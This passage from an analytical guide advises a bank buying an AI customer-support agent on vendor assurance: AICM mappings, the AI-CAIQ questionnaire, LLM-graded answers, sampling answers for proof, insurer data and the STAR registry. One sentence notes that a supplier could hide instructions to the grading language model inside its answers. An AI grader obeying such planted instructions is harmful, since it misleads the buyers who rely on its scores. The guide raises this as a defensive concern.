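Many vendors already hold a certificate against some other standard and would rather not start again with the AICM. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore publishes mappings between the AICM and other documents. For each of the 247 objectives, a mapping records no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. Bregkou gives these totals:

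| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, the German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| The EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

"No gap" means that, in the mappers' judgement, the other document already covers the AICM objective. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CCM v4.0 Addendum* (2022) shows the direction of comparison more clearly. It compares the older matrix with a Japanese government security programme, and its stated purpose is to find gaps in the programme relative to the matrix. So the figure of 210 means that AIC4 covers 210 of the AICM's objectives, not that the AICM covers 85% of AIC4. Catteddu wrote in 2025 that reverse mappings,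 showing what the AICM lacks, would follow.

The ISO mapping compares two texts and does not examine any company's practice. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) calls it "control-by-control". If an AICM objective and an ISO requirement both called for regular risk reviews, the mapping would show no gap, even if a certified vendor had skipped its last two reviews. The certificate is some evidence that the vendor does the reviews, but the mapping adds no further evidence.

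Bregkou nearly blurs this difference by saying that organisations certified against AIC4 would need "minimal additional control implementation" to meet the AICM. That may be a fair estimate of the remaining work for a firm that does everything its certificate requires, but it isn't a reason for the bank to skip questions about the refund function.

The rows are also hard to compare with each other. The draft ISO mapping that the Cloud Security Alliance released for review in 2025 covered ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by" two general security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002 (*AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*). If the published count still relies on them, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 alone covers fewer than 145 objectives. That would help explain why the count shows a full gap on only 5 objectives, even though ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing AI and the catalogue includes datacentre security.

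AIUC-1 appears to have had no such help. Bregkou says that 97 of its 104 full gaps concern general matters, such as physical security and staffing, that the standard deliberately leaves to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Excluding those 97, AIUC-1 has no gap on 70 of the remaining 150 objectives (47%) and a full gap on 7. The Cloud Security Alliance rates its alignment as "High", the same as for ISO/IEC 42001, although AIUC-1's raw count is much lower.

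NIST's low figure has a similar explanation. The two NIST documents in the mapping are guides to managing risk, and NIST keeps its detailed safeguards in a separate catalogue, SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares that catalogue with an earlier version of the AICM and estimates average coverage at 74.4%, but rates only 37 of the 243 objectives as fully covered. NIST's coverage therefore depends heavily on which NIST document is used and how strictly "covered" is defined.

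The mappings are most useful as a list of things to ask about. If a vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank can start by asking about whichever of its critical objectives are among the 102 with a partial or full gap, since even perfect compliance with the standard might not satisfy them.

### Other lists, and the case for a shared one

NIST has also been working on control lists for AI. *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (Huang, 2025) describes these planned "control overlays", which select safeguards from SP 800-53 and adapt them to a particular use. NIST proposed five, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would be the closest match for the bank. In September 2025, NIST expected to release a first public draft in early 2026.

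A companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile covers more than the bank needs, including using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The bank should check the current status of both documents with NIST before writing either into a contract, because a vendor may otherwise follow draft wording that NIST has since changed.

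ETSI, a European standards body, has gone further with EN 304 223, a finished European standard published around the start of 2026 that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It has 13 principles, arranged by stages of a system's life from design to retirement, and is much shorter than the AICM. It also separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, which would help the bank decide what to insist on.

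Huang sees the NIST overlays and the AICM as complementary. The overlays suit organisations that already use SP 800-53, and the AICM suits those that run AI in the cloud. Huang helped lead the AICM's development, so this view isn't neutral, but it seems right for the bank. If the bank's security team already works from SP 800-53, the overlays may take less work to adapt. Otherwise, the AICM has the advantage of role-specific guidelines and a matching questionnaire.

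The best argument for a shared catalogue, despite its vague wording, is that everyone can check against the same list. If the bank asks three vendors about AIS-11, it can compare their answers. If each vendor describes its security in its own way, one may write five pages on encryption and never mention the agent's tools, and the bank might not notice. A vendor with hundreds of customers also benefits, because it can prepare one set of evidence rather than answer hundreds of different lists. The wording has to be general to work for a hospital's scheduling assistant as well as a bank's refund agent, and the guidelines supply some of the missing detail.

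This defence is persuasive as long as buyers add their own specifics. Three vendors could all answer "yes" to "establish security boundaries for agents", and the bank would learn almost nothing from the answers, even though they are comparable. The bank should send the vendor the relevant AICM objectives together with its own narrower requirements, and ask for evidence on both.

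## Send a questionnaire and check the answers

The bank can send the vendor the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which rewrites the Alliance's AICM objectives as questions. The bank can also add a few questions of its own. The questionnaire has 320 questions, about 1.3 per objective, because an objective with several parts can need more than one. For example, the objective to establish audit policies leads to the question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

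### What a "yes" commits the vendor to

The Cloud Security Alliance has filled in part of the form already, and the vendor completes the rest.

| Part of the form | Who fills it in | In the row for AIS-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Control specification | Cloud Security Alliance | "Establish security boundaries for agents." |
| Question | Cloud Security Alliance | Whether the vendor has established them |
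| Taxonomy | Cloud Security Alliance | Labels for the lifecycle stage and the kind of asset, which help the bank sort the rows |
| Answer | The vendor | Yes, no or not applicable |
| Justification | The vendor | How the boundaries work, and what evidence exists |

The AI-CAIQ extends an older questionnaire for cloud services. The fourth version of that questionnaire, which the Cloud Security Alliance released in 2021, added features for showing how a supplier and its customers share responsibility. The bank should look for the same information in the vendor's AI-CAIQ, since the vendor may answer "yes" when the model company runs the safeguard or when it expects the bank to run it.

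The bank should also check which version of the questionnaire the vendor answered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), a guide to which columns a supplier completes, covers version 1.0.2, the version suppliers could submit to the public registry at the time. A vendor that filled in the form last winter will have answered an older set of questions.

The AIS-11 specification is so broad that a vendor answering "yes" commits only to having some kind of boundary when it filled in the form. The justification column is therefore more useful than the "yes", and the bank learns very little if the vendor leaves it empty.

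### Asking for something the bank can check

Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) handles this problem well. The university's Data Ethics Committee uses the form to review proposed uses of AI. Under each question, the committee lists the details a complete answer needs and gives an example of an answer that is too vague and one that is specific enough. The form also has a box for the product version under review.

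The bank could do the same for the question it cares about most. Both answers below are invented.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have you established security boundaries for the agent? | When a logged-in customer asks the agent for someone else's record, which component refuses? Send its settings and the log of a refused attempt, with the date and the version number. |
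| Answer | Yes. We follow industry best practice and the principle of least privilege. | The records service refuses. It takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores any identity that the model supplies. We attach the settings and a log from 3 November, version 4.2. |
| What the bank can do next | Ask again | Compare 4.2 with the version on sale, read the settings, and repeat the attempt from a test account |

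To answer the strong question, a vendor that relies on its system prompt has to either admit that or tell a lie that one test would expose. The length of the answer matters little, since "Describe in detail your approach to agent security" would get the bank two pages of prose with nothing to check.

Strong questions take more work on both sides because each one applies to only one product. The bank can write perhaps a dozen, for the objectives whose failure would stop the purchase, and use the standard form for the rest.

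### Valid-AI-ted, a language model that grades the answers

Reading 320 justifications is slow, and in June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched a tool called Valid-AI-ted to automate some of the work. At first the tool graded the cloud questionnaire, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, it has been used on AI-CAIQs since 20 November 2025.

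The supplier uploads its completed questionnaire, and a language model grades the answers against a standard rubric. For the cloud version, the Cloud Security Alliance based the rubric on its implementation guidance for the Cloud Controls Matrix. The supplier receives a private report with scores for each question and domain, and feedback on each control. A supplier that passes can display a badge on the registry and on its website. The Cloud Security Alliance didn't give a pass mark when it announced the tool, though it offers the rubric and prompts to companies that license the matrix.

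Members of the Cloud Security Alliance can submit as often as they like for free. Non-members pay $595 and can correct and resubmit up to 10 times.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a pass shows that the supplier took care over its self-assessment and has reached a "robust security baseline". The claim about care is plausible, because a supplier that ticked "yes" 320 times and left the justifications blank should fail. Buyers benefit from having those forms filtered out, and a single rubric gives more consistent results than dozens of analysts would.

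The second half doesn't follow, because the grader reads only the answers and never examines the system. Suppose two vendors submit the same well-written paragraph about a records service that checks the customer's identity. One vendor runs that service. The other designed and documented it but switched it off because it slowed the agent down. Both answers should get about the same score, so the score can't help the bank tell which vendor runs the service.

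Resubmission makes the problem worse. When the feedback identifies a weak answer, a supplier can fix the safeguard or just rewrite the answer, which is much less work. Repeated attempts also help a careless supplier by luck alone, as they do with attack tests. A supplier with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 91% chance of passing at least once in 11 independent attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance presents resubmission as a way for a maturing organisation to improve, and some suppliers will use it that way, but those that only rewrite their answers can get the same badge.

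A supplier could also hide instructions to the grader in its answers, as the candidate in David C's example did in a CV. The Cloud Security Alliance may well screen for this, and a supplier it caught would suffer badly, so this is probably a minor risk compared with polished exaggeration.

In *Valid-AI-ted* (Reavis, 2025), the organisation's chief executive predicts that buyers will soon filter the registry by score. Reavis also describes a longer-term aim of drawing evidence continuously from suppliers' configuration settings, audit logs and monitoring systems. That would address much of the objection, since a switched-off service would show up in the settings. Until then, the bank can treat a badge as a sign that the form is worth reading. It should also ask the vendor for the full report, and for the reports from any failed attempts, because the low-scoring questions are good ones to follow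 up.

### Answers that a machine wrote

Suppliers can also get a language model to write the answers. These tools differ in what they draw on.

SafeBase's *AI Questionnaire Assistance (AIQA)* drafts answers from a supplier's own library, which can include documents, past updates to customers, and policies and controls stored in the compliance software Drata. If the library is up to date, these answers could be more accurate than those of a salesperson working from memory. In IBM's *Auto assist questionnaire*, a demonstration for programmers, a language model fills in a risk questionnaire after seeing example responses for other uses of AI.

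A supplier using Aguardic uploads only the questionnaire and a one- or two-sentence description of its product, and the company promises an editable draft in 20 to 60 seconds. The draft includes citations to security frameworks and "evidence descriptions". From so short a description, the tool can describe the evidence that such a product ought to have, but it can't verify that the evidence exists. A busy supplier might send the draft without correcting it.

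Fluent, detailed answers used to be some evidence of competence, because writing them took someone who understood the system. If 85% of sound vendors and 40% of unsound ones could once produce a convincing set, receiving one would have raised the bank's confidence that a vendor was sound from 50% to 68%. If the tools now let 95% of sound vendors and 85% of unsound ones produce one, the same answers raise that confidence only to 53%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

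Buyers are automating their side too. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) survey, 44% of organisations had fully or partly adopted AI in their work on supplier risk. KPMG's *Global Third-Party Risk Management Survey* (2026) found more than half exploring it but only a quarter calling it "very effective". One model could draft the vendor's answers, a second grade them and a third summarise them for the bank, without anyone examining the agent itself.

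The bank can ask the vendor to name an engineer who has read and approved each critical answer. It can also ask for attachments that a drafting tool can't supply, such as the log in the strong question above. It doesn't need to ban drafting tools, and it couldn't enforce a ban.

### Whether buyers believe the answers

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* surveyed 154 professionals who manage supplier risk, about two-thirds of them in financial services. Questionnaires were the most common assessment method, used by 84% of their organisations. Only 34% of respondents said they believed the answers, and that share was about the same however long the questionnaire was.

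A possible reason is that a questionnaire can't do much to separate good suppliers from bad ones when nearly all of them pass perfectly. In 81% of the programmes in the same survey, at least three-quarters of suppliers passed with no exceptions, but only 14% of the professionals were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements.

In a follow-up, the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), only 4% of 112 respondents were highly confident that suppliers' answers matched their actual security. The earlier figure of 14% came from a different question, so the difference doesn't show that confidence fell.

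Both surveys have weaknesses. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and it recruited many of the 2020 respondents at its own workshops. More importantly, the surveys record opinions, and a risk manager who distrusts every answer may be wrong about most of them. But the Cloud Security Alliance, the body behind the AI-CAIQ, has also published the complaint on its blog. *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) argues that buyers have to take suppliers at their word and that answers can go out of date before the supplier starts work.

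Survey answers can be as unreliable as questionnaire answers. The Cyentia Institute reported that 23% of firms had a security breach through a supplier in the previous year. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing supplier risk, reported that 90% had at least one breach or incident, with an average of 12. Different samples and a looser definition of "incident" could explain some of the gap, but neither number is reliable enough to show whether questionnaires prevent breaches.

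### Whether the answers predict losses

Insurers have better evidence because they can see which customers later make claims. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan asks companies to complete a long self-assessment of their security. In its 2023 study *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan matched the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, counting both paid claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. About 9.6% of companies had at least one or the other.

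The analysts reduced nearly every question to yes or no, then calculated a "signal strength" for each:

signal strength = P(event | company answered "no") / P(event | company answered "yes")

A value of 2 means that companies answering "no" had events twice as often as those answering "yes". The strongest question, at 5.58, was whether a company's software automatically enforces secure settings on its machines. Others were much weaker, and for a few, companies answering "yes" had events more often. For example, companies that required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) for administrators had slightly more events than those that didn't, with a signal of 0.85. Companies that answered "yes" to all three questions on the subject did better, with a combined signal of 1.44.

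The answers do predict something, but how much a particular answer should change anyone's mind also depends on how many companies give it. If a share *y* of companies answer "yes", the signal strength is *S*, and the overall rate of events is 9.6%, then the rate among those answering "yes" is 9.6% / (*y* + (1 − *y*) × *S*). The last two columns below are calculated with this formula, assuming the overall rate applies to the same companies.

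| Does the company… | Answered "yes" | Signal strength | Events if "yes" | Events if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enforce secure settings automatically? | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| control administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool? | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| aim to fix high-severity flaws within a week? | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
| send staff test phishing emails every year? | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |

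A "yes" to the strongest question only lowers the estimated risk from 9.6% to 8.1%, because almost everyone says it, but a "no" is alarming. For the two questions that most companies couldn't answer "yes" to, a "yes" roughly halves the estimated risk. When the bank chooses its own questions, it should include some that an average vendor would have to answer "no" to.

Marsh McLennan goes too far in describing signal strength as the effect of a safeguard. The analysts considered each question separately, but a company that enforces secure settings probably does many other things well. Industry matters too, since 18.8% of education organisations had an event, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. The 5.58 figure also depends on the 4% of companies that answered "no", which may be a small group. The answers can still be useful for prediction, but they're a poor basis for saying that one safeguard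 would have prevented a given breach.

By Marsh McLennan's 2025 update, simple "yes" answers had become less informative because more companies could give them. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with software that detects attacks on individual computers had risen from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target date for fixing critical flaws from 53% to 89%. Multi-factor authentication was close to universal.

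Questions about extent and quality still distinguished companies from one another. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25-point rise in the share of computers with detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds. Companies that regularly rehearsed their breach response were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that the quality of staff training appeared to matter more than its frequency.

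The bank can copy this approach. Nearly every vendor will say "yes" to "Do you log the agent's actions?" If the bank instead asks "What share of last month's refunds and record lookups appears in the log, and how did you count them?", the answers will vary, and some vendors will discover that they don't know.

It is uncertain how far the insurance results apply to AI vendors. Marsh's questions concern ordinary company security, such as passwords and laptops, and none of the results above bears on whether a customer can trick a language model. Version 1.1 of the AI-CAIQ only came out in June 2026, so it's too early to compare vendors' answers with a year of incidents. The incentives also differ, because a company that misleads its insurer risks losing its cover when it most needs it, while a vendor that exaggerates to a customer may face no penalty unless the contract creates one.

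### Checking a random sample

The bank can't verify 320 answers, but it can ask for proof of some of them and let the vendor know in advance that it will. Suppose that 32 of the answers are false and the bank picks 20 at random. The chance that the first pick is true is 288/320. If it is, the chance that the second is also true is 287/319, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives the chance that the bank finds nothing wrong:

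P(no false answer in the sample) = (288/320) × (287/319) × … × (269/301) ≈ 0.11

So by checking only 6% of the form, the bank has about an 89% chance of picking at least one false answer. The chance is lower when the vendor has given only a few false answers.

| False answers out of 320 | Proof of 20 | Proof of 40 | Proof of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 46% |
| 10 | 48% | 74% | 88% |
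| 32 | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the proof would expose a false answer, which depends on what proof the bank accepts. A policy document proves only that somebody wrote a policy. A screenshot of a setting is better, though the vendor chose when to take it. Watching an engineer open the live settings on a video call is better still. If the proof exposes only half of the false answers it covers, the chance of catching at least one of the 32 with a sample of 20 falls from 89% to 65%.

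Sampling also works only where the questions are specific. A random sample of vague ones will mostly produce documents that are consistent with anything.

Even if all 20 proofs are convincing, other answers on the form could be false. If 43 were false, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. So a clean result is reasonable evidence against many more false answers than that, but weak evidence against a few, and one of those few could be the answer about customer records.

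For that reason, the bank should ask for proof of the answer to every critical question, then do the same for 20 of the other questions, drawn at random, to find out how careful the vendor is in general. It should make the draw after the answers arrive, so that the vendor can't prepare only the answers that the bank will check.

If the sample turns up one false answer, the best simple guess is that about 16 of the 320 are false, though the true number could be much higher or lower. The mistake may be innocent, for example if somebody copied last year's form or a drafting tool used an old policy. The bank should ask for the cause and take a second sample. If the vendor finds the mistake, corrects it and checks similar answers without being asked, that is some useful evidence about how the vendor works.

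### When to send one

Questionnaires are most useful when a buyer has far more suppliers than it can examine. The Ponemon-Sullivan Privacy Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, a summary of the ProcessUnity survey, reports that organisations had an average of 2,643 suppliers and assessed only 36% of them. A buyer won't run attack tests on that many suppliers. But questionnaires also take work. ProcessUnity found that 63% of organisations spent more than 40 hours of staff time on one assessment, and that on average 27% of suppliers never replied.

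Shorter questionnaires tailored to each purchase would help. *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management*, published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and risk managers, criticises broad questionnaires, including the Cloud Security Alliance's cloud questionnaire. It argues that a supplier's risk depends on how the supplier connects to the buyer's data and systems. By that reasoning, the bank should ask the supplier of a tool for drafting internal newsletters only a few questions, but ask the support-agent vendor to answer both the AI-CAIQ and the bank's own list.

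A questionnaire is also useful for early screening. A vendor that admits it has no log of the agent's actions saves everyone several weeks. "No" answers are the most reliable on the form, because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness. The bank should not automatically penalize every "no", or vendors will stop admitting weaknesses.

The bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract. The Cyentia Institute found that 49% of supplier-risk programmes could block a new supplier over security concerns, but only 28% could end a contract with an existing one. Even so, in the ProcessUnity survey, only 16% of organisations completed 90% or more of the necessary fixes before a supplier started work, and 18% completed none.

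Finally, the bank can use the answers as a record. It can attach the critical ones to the contract, require the vendor to report any change that would make one of them untrue, and reserve the right to ask for proof at any time. The notice requirement fills a common gap, since 45% of organisations in the same survey received updates on a supplier's security once a year or never. A salesperson who might have ticked "yes" without thinking is also more likely to ask an engineer first if a wrong answer would breach the contract.

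## Look up a public registry

The vendor may already have published a completed questionnaire in the STAR Registry, which lists cloud services as well as AI, so the bank may not need to ask for one. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes each vendor's listing, with its level, any badges and the documents the vendor submitted.

Publishing a document saves work, although it doesn't make the document more accurate. Qvalia, a cloud supplier, tells customers that its listing means "one less custom questionnaire", since anyone can download its answers on 283 controls. The bank can also compare vendors before speaking to them. Most entries are dated, which a salesperson's file may not be.

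People outside the sale can also read a published answer. A vendor's former engineer might notice a false answer on a public website, but would never see one in a spreadsheet emailed to the bank. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes how a company called Gratis Internet was caught breaking its published privacy policy. After users complained in 2004, TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, investigated Gratis and cleared it. A later lawsuit by the New York Attorney General revealed that Gratis had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users, which the policy ruled out.

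### The levels of STAR for AI

STAR for AI has two levels, and suppliers have had four routes to the second since November 2026. The table draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* and Catugal's (2026) news report, *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*.

| Listing | What the supplier needs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | AI-CAIQ answers | Nobody outside the supplier |
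| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | AI-CAIQ answers that pass the automated grading | A language model, which reads only the answers |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 route | Graded answers, and an information-security certificate extended to cover the AICM | An accredited certification body |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 route | Graded answers, and an AI-management certificate extended to cover the AICM | An accredited certification body |
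| Level 2, combined route | Graded answers, and both certificates extended to cover the AICM | An accredited certification body |
| Level 2, attestation | Graded answers, and a SOC 2 report extended to cover the AICM | An accredited assessment firm |

All four Level 2 routes lead to the same badge, so the bank has to open the listing to see which one the vendor took. A vendor on the first route, for example, doesn't need a certified system for managing AI. According to Catugal, the attestation route is for companies that want independent validation of both the design and the operating effectiveness of their AI controls. That route is the closest match for the bank's question of whether safeguards worked all year.

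The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) had already announced a Level 2 a year before the November 2026 launch, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it. This "initial" version required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had passed Valid-AI-ted. An independent auditor therefore examined the supplier's management system, but only a language model assessed the supplier's answers about the AICM. Under the 2026 rules, the auditor's work also covers the AICM.

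A badge from the first year is therefore weaker evidence than one earned under the new rules, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Andesite (2026), which sells software for investigating security alerts, announced in January that it had reached Level 2 "following an independent assessment" of its AI security, risk management and governance. Under the rules at the time, the independent part was the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Andesite* (2024) correctly labelled the entry as a graded questionnaire plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the same page described a certification that combines two ISO standards with the AICM. A buyer who read only the description could think an auditor had checked Andesite against the AICM.

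It is hard to say how many AI services have reached each level, because the published totals cover the whole registry, including ordinary cloud services, and one supplier can account for several assessments. Reavis reported more than 4,000 assessments in 2025, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* page still listed "over 3,400" in February 2026. Few companies reached Level 2 for AI at first. Andesite was the third, ten weeks after the level opened, and Theta Lake (2026) announced that it had joined in May. A bank that required Level 2 that winter would have ruled out nearly every vendor.

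### How to read a listing

The bank should start with the supplier's legal name, which it can take from the draft contract, because a registry entry may contain several names. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for 201 Creations LLC* (2026) covers an AI agent called Ringle that answers phone calls and chats, but the company description is for "Blazar Software Solutions". A buyer who knew only one of the three names could easily miss the entry or open the listing of a different company with a similar name.

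The buyer next checks which service the listing covers. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) covered the company's programming interface and three versions of ChatGPT. If the bank's vendor had built its agent on that interface, the listing would cover only OpenAI's part. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gave the company's name as the service, so a buyer would have to read the certificate to learn which products it covered.

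The bank should check which assessment the supplier posted, because a supplier can be listed on the STAR Registry without having published any answers about AI security. OpenAI's listing had only the older cloud questionnaire, and Anthropic's had only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Ringle's listing had no AI-CAIQ either, although Ringle is an AI agent.

Suppliers' own descriptions of their level are not always reliable. ĀYŌDÈ (2026), an education company, announced a "STAR Level 1 Attestation" that made its security "transparent and verifiable". In this programme, Level 1 is a self-assessment, and attestation is the name of a Level 2 route that involves an outside firm.

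The version numbers on a listing refer to the assessments. Andesite's AI questionnaire was version 1.0.2 and the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026) was version 1.1.0, but neither listing gave a version number for the product. The bank will have to ask the vendor which version of the agent it described and what it has changed since.

The bank may also have to work out an entry's age or expiry date. Andesite's entries had no expiry dates, only "created or renewed" dates, and its Level 2 entry had no date at all. CybersecTools' *BARR Advisory CSA STAR*, a product-directory page, says that in the cloud programme self-assessments and attestations last one year and certifications last three. If the AI programme has the same rule for self-assessments, Andesite's AI questionnaire of 22 December 2025 is due for renewal on 22 December 2026. The bank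 can treat an undated entry as being as old as its oldest part, which for Andesite's Level 2 entry was the ISO certificate entry of 19 December 2025.

Then the bank should read the documents. In the first version of Level 2, the Cloud Security Alliance let vendors answer "yes" to a question even where a control had minor gaps, as long as they described the gaps and gave a plan and a target date for fixing them. If the vendor promised to separate its customers' cached answers by September, the bank can ask in December for proof that it did.

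Knowing who submitted the entry also helps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), a guide to submissions, requires the auditor to submit a certification, which makes it harder for a supplier to post a certificate it doesn't hold. For attestations, the Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* directs suppliers to the form for submitting on their own behalf, so the bank should ask for the full report.

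Some listings also carry marks from other bodies. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting listed suppliers display a trustmark for AIUC-1 certification, which involves red-teaming the agent every quarter. The bank's top question is whether someone can trick the agent into revealing records. This mark could be more informative on that question than the STAR level, if the vendor will share the red-teaming results.

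### What it means when a supplier isn't there

Joining the STAR Registry is voluntary, so a vendor that isn't listed may be insecure, or may be too new or too busy to have applied. Other public registers have different listing rules, so an absence means something different in each.

| Register | Who or what appears in it | What an absence tells the bank |
|---|---|---|
| STAR Registry | Suppliers that chose to submit something | Very little, unless the vendor says it is listed |
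| EU database of high-risk AI systems | Systems that the law classes as high-risk, once the duties apply | Nothing yet. Later, that the system isn't high-risk, that its entry isn't public, or that its provider is breaking the law |
| FedRAMP Marketplace | Cloud services that have been through the US government's security review, or are going through it | Nothing about a vendor that doesn't sell to US agencies |
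| CVE list | Publicly disclosed software flaws | Nobody has published a numbered flaw in this product |
| AI Incident Database | Reported cases of harm involving AI systems | Nobody has reported a case |

The EU database is the only one of these that will be compulsory for a whole class of AI systems. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems will have to register them before putting them on the market, though the public won't see some entries, such as those for policing. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Even after that, the bank's support agent probably won't need an entry, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding which customers can have a loan but not answering questions or issuing small refunds.

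A product's absence from a registry is most informative when it contradicts what the vendor said. If a salesperson says the product is on the FedRAMP Marketplace and it isn't there, the bank has learned something important about the vendor from a few minutes' work.

If the bank finds nothing in a register of failures, that is only weak evidence of security. The CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a shared identifier. It works best for software that customers install, because they need to know when to update. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can often fix a flaw without telling anyone. The AI Incident Database gets many of its reports from the press, which may never cover a small vendor's leak.

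A long list of flaws isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because researchers examine popular products more closely and some suppliers publish flaws that others would fix quietly. The bank learns more from how long each fix took and whether the same kind of flaw keeps coming back. It should also search for the open-source libraries inside the agent, such as the one that opens PDF attachments, since flaws in those are much more likely to have identifiers.

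AI-specific flaws may become easier to look up. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's charitable foundation can now assign CVE identifiers. The Alliance could one day show a supplier's known flaws beside its badges. In August, Andesite's listing had five entries, all assessments or certificates.

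### When the seal attracts the wrong firms

The vendors with the most to gain from a badge may be the ones a buyer would otherwise distrust. Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when the people who take up an offer are worse than average in a way the other side can't see. Edelman's study is the classic evidence that it can happen with certificates.

Edelman took about half a million popular websites and compared those that held a privacy seal with those that didn't. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, gave each web form a different email address, and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware.

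| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. At that ratio, seeing the seal would lower the probability that a site is trustworthy from 50% to 31%.

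TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with web forms or downloads, so the complexity of their sites probably doesn't explain the result. A stronger objection is that the tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal, so some of the 50 bad sites may have met all of TRUSTe's requirements. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good practice, which is probably true. Edelman also discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

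Edelman attributes the better result for BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, to its closer checks on applicants. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only three BBBOnLine sites failed, and the scheme's advantage over uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. Among the complicated sites, its members did worse, but not significantly. The stricter scheme also stayed small, with 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

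TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, Edelman's result could still hold, because they describe how TRUSTe treated applicants, not how the sites behaved afterwards. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) reported the same finding for TRUSTe and extended the work to search engines, but it adds little independent confirmation because it has the same author.

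Edelman suggests that worthless seals persist because some users learn to ignore them slowly or never do. Kim's *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy* modestly supports this with an experiment on 209 undergraduates, in which trust in a well-known seal carried over to something unfamiliar.

Level 1 of STAR for AI, like TRUSTe's scheme, relies mainly on what applicants say about themselves, but it publishes their answers, and its readers include professional security teams. This only protects buyers who read the answers. Someone who sees only the badge on a vendor's website is in much the same position as TRUSTe's users. Testing whether STAR for AI has the same problem would require comparing incidents at listed and unlisted AI suppliers, and Level 2 is still too new for that.

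### Who runs the registry

Catteddu, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief technology officer, said in *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk STAR Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* that the registry's original aim was to make the industry more transparent and encourage suppliers to compete on security. A voluntary registry can do this before a law is passed, and its operators can change the questions as attacks change. It can also cover products like the support agent that the EU database will probably leave out.

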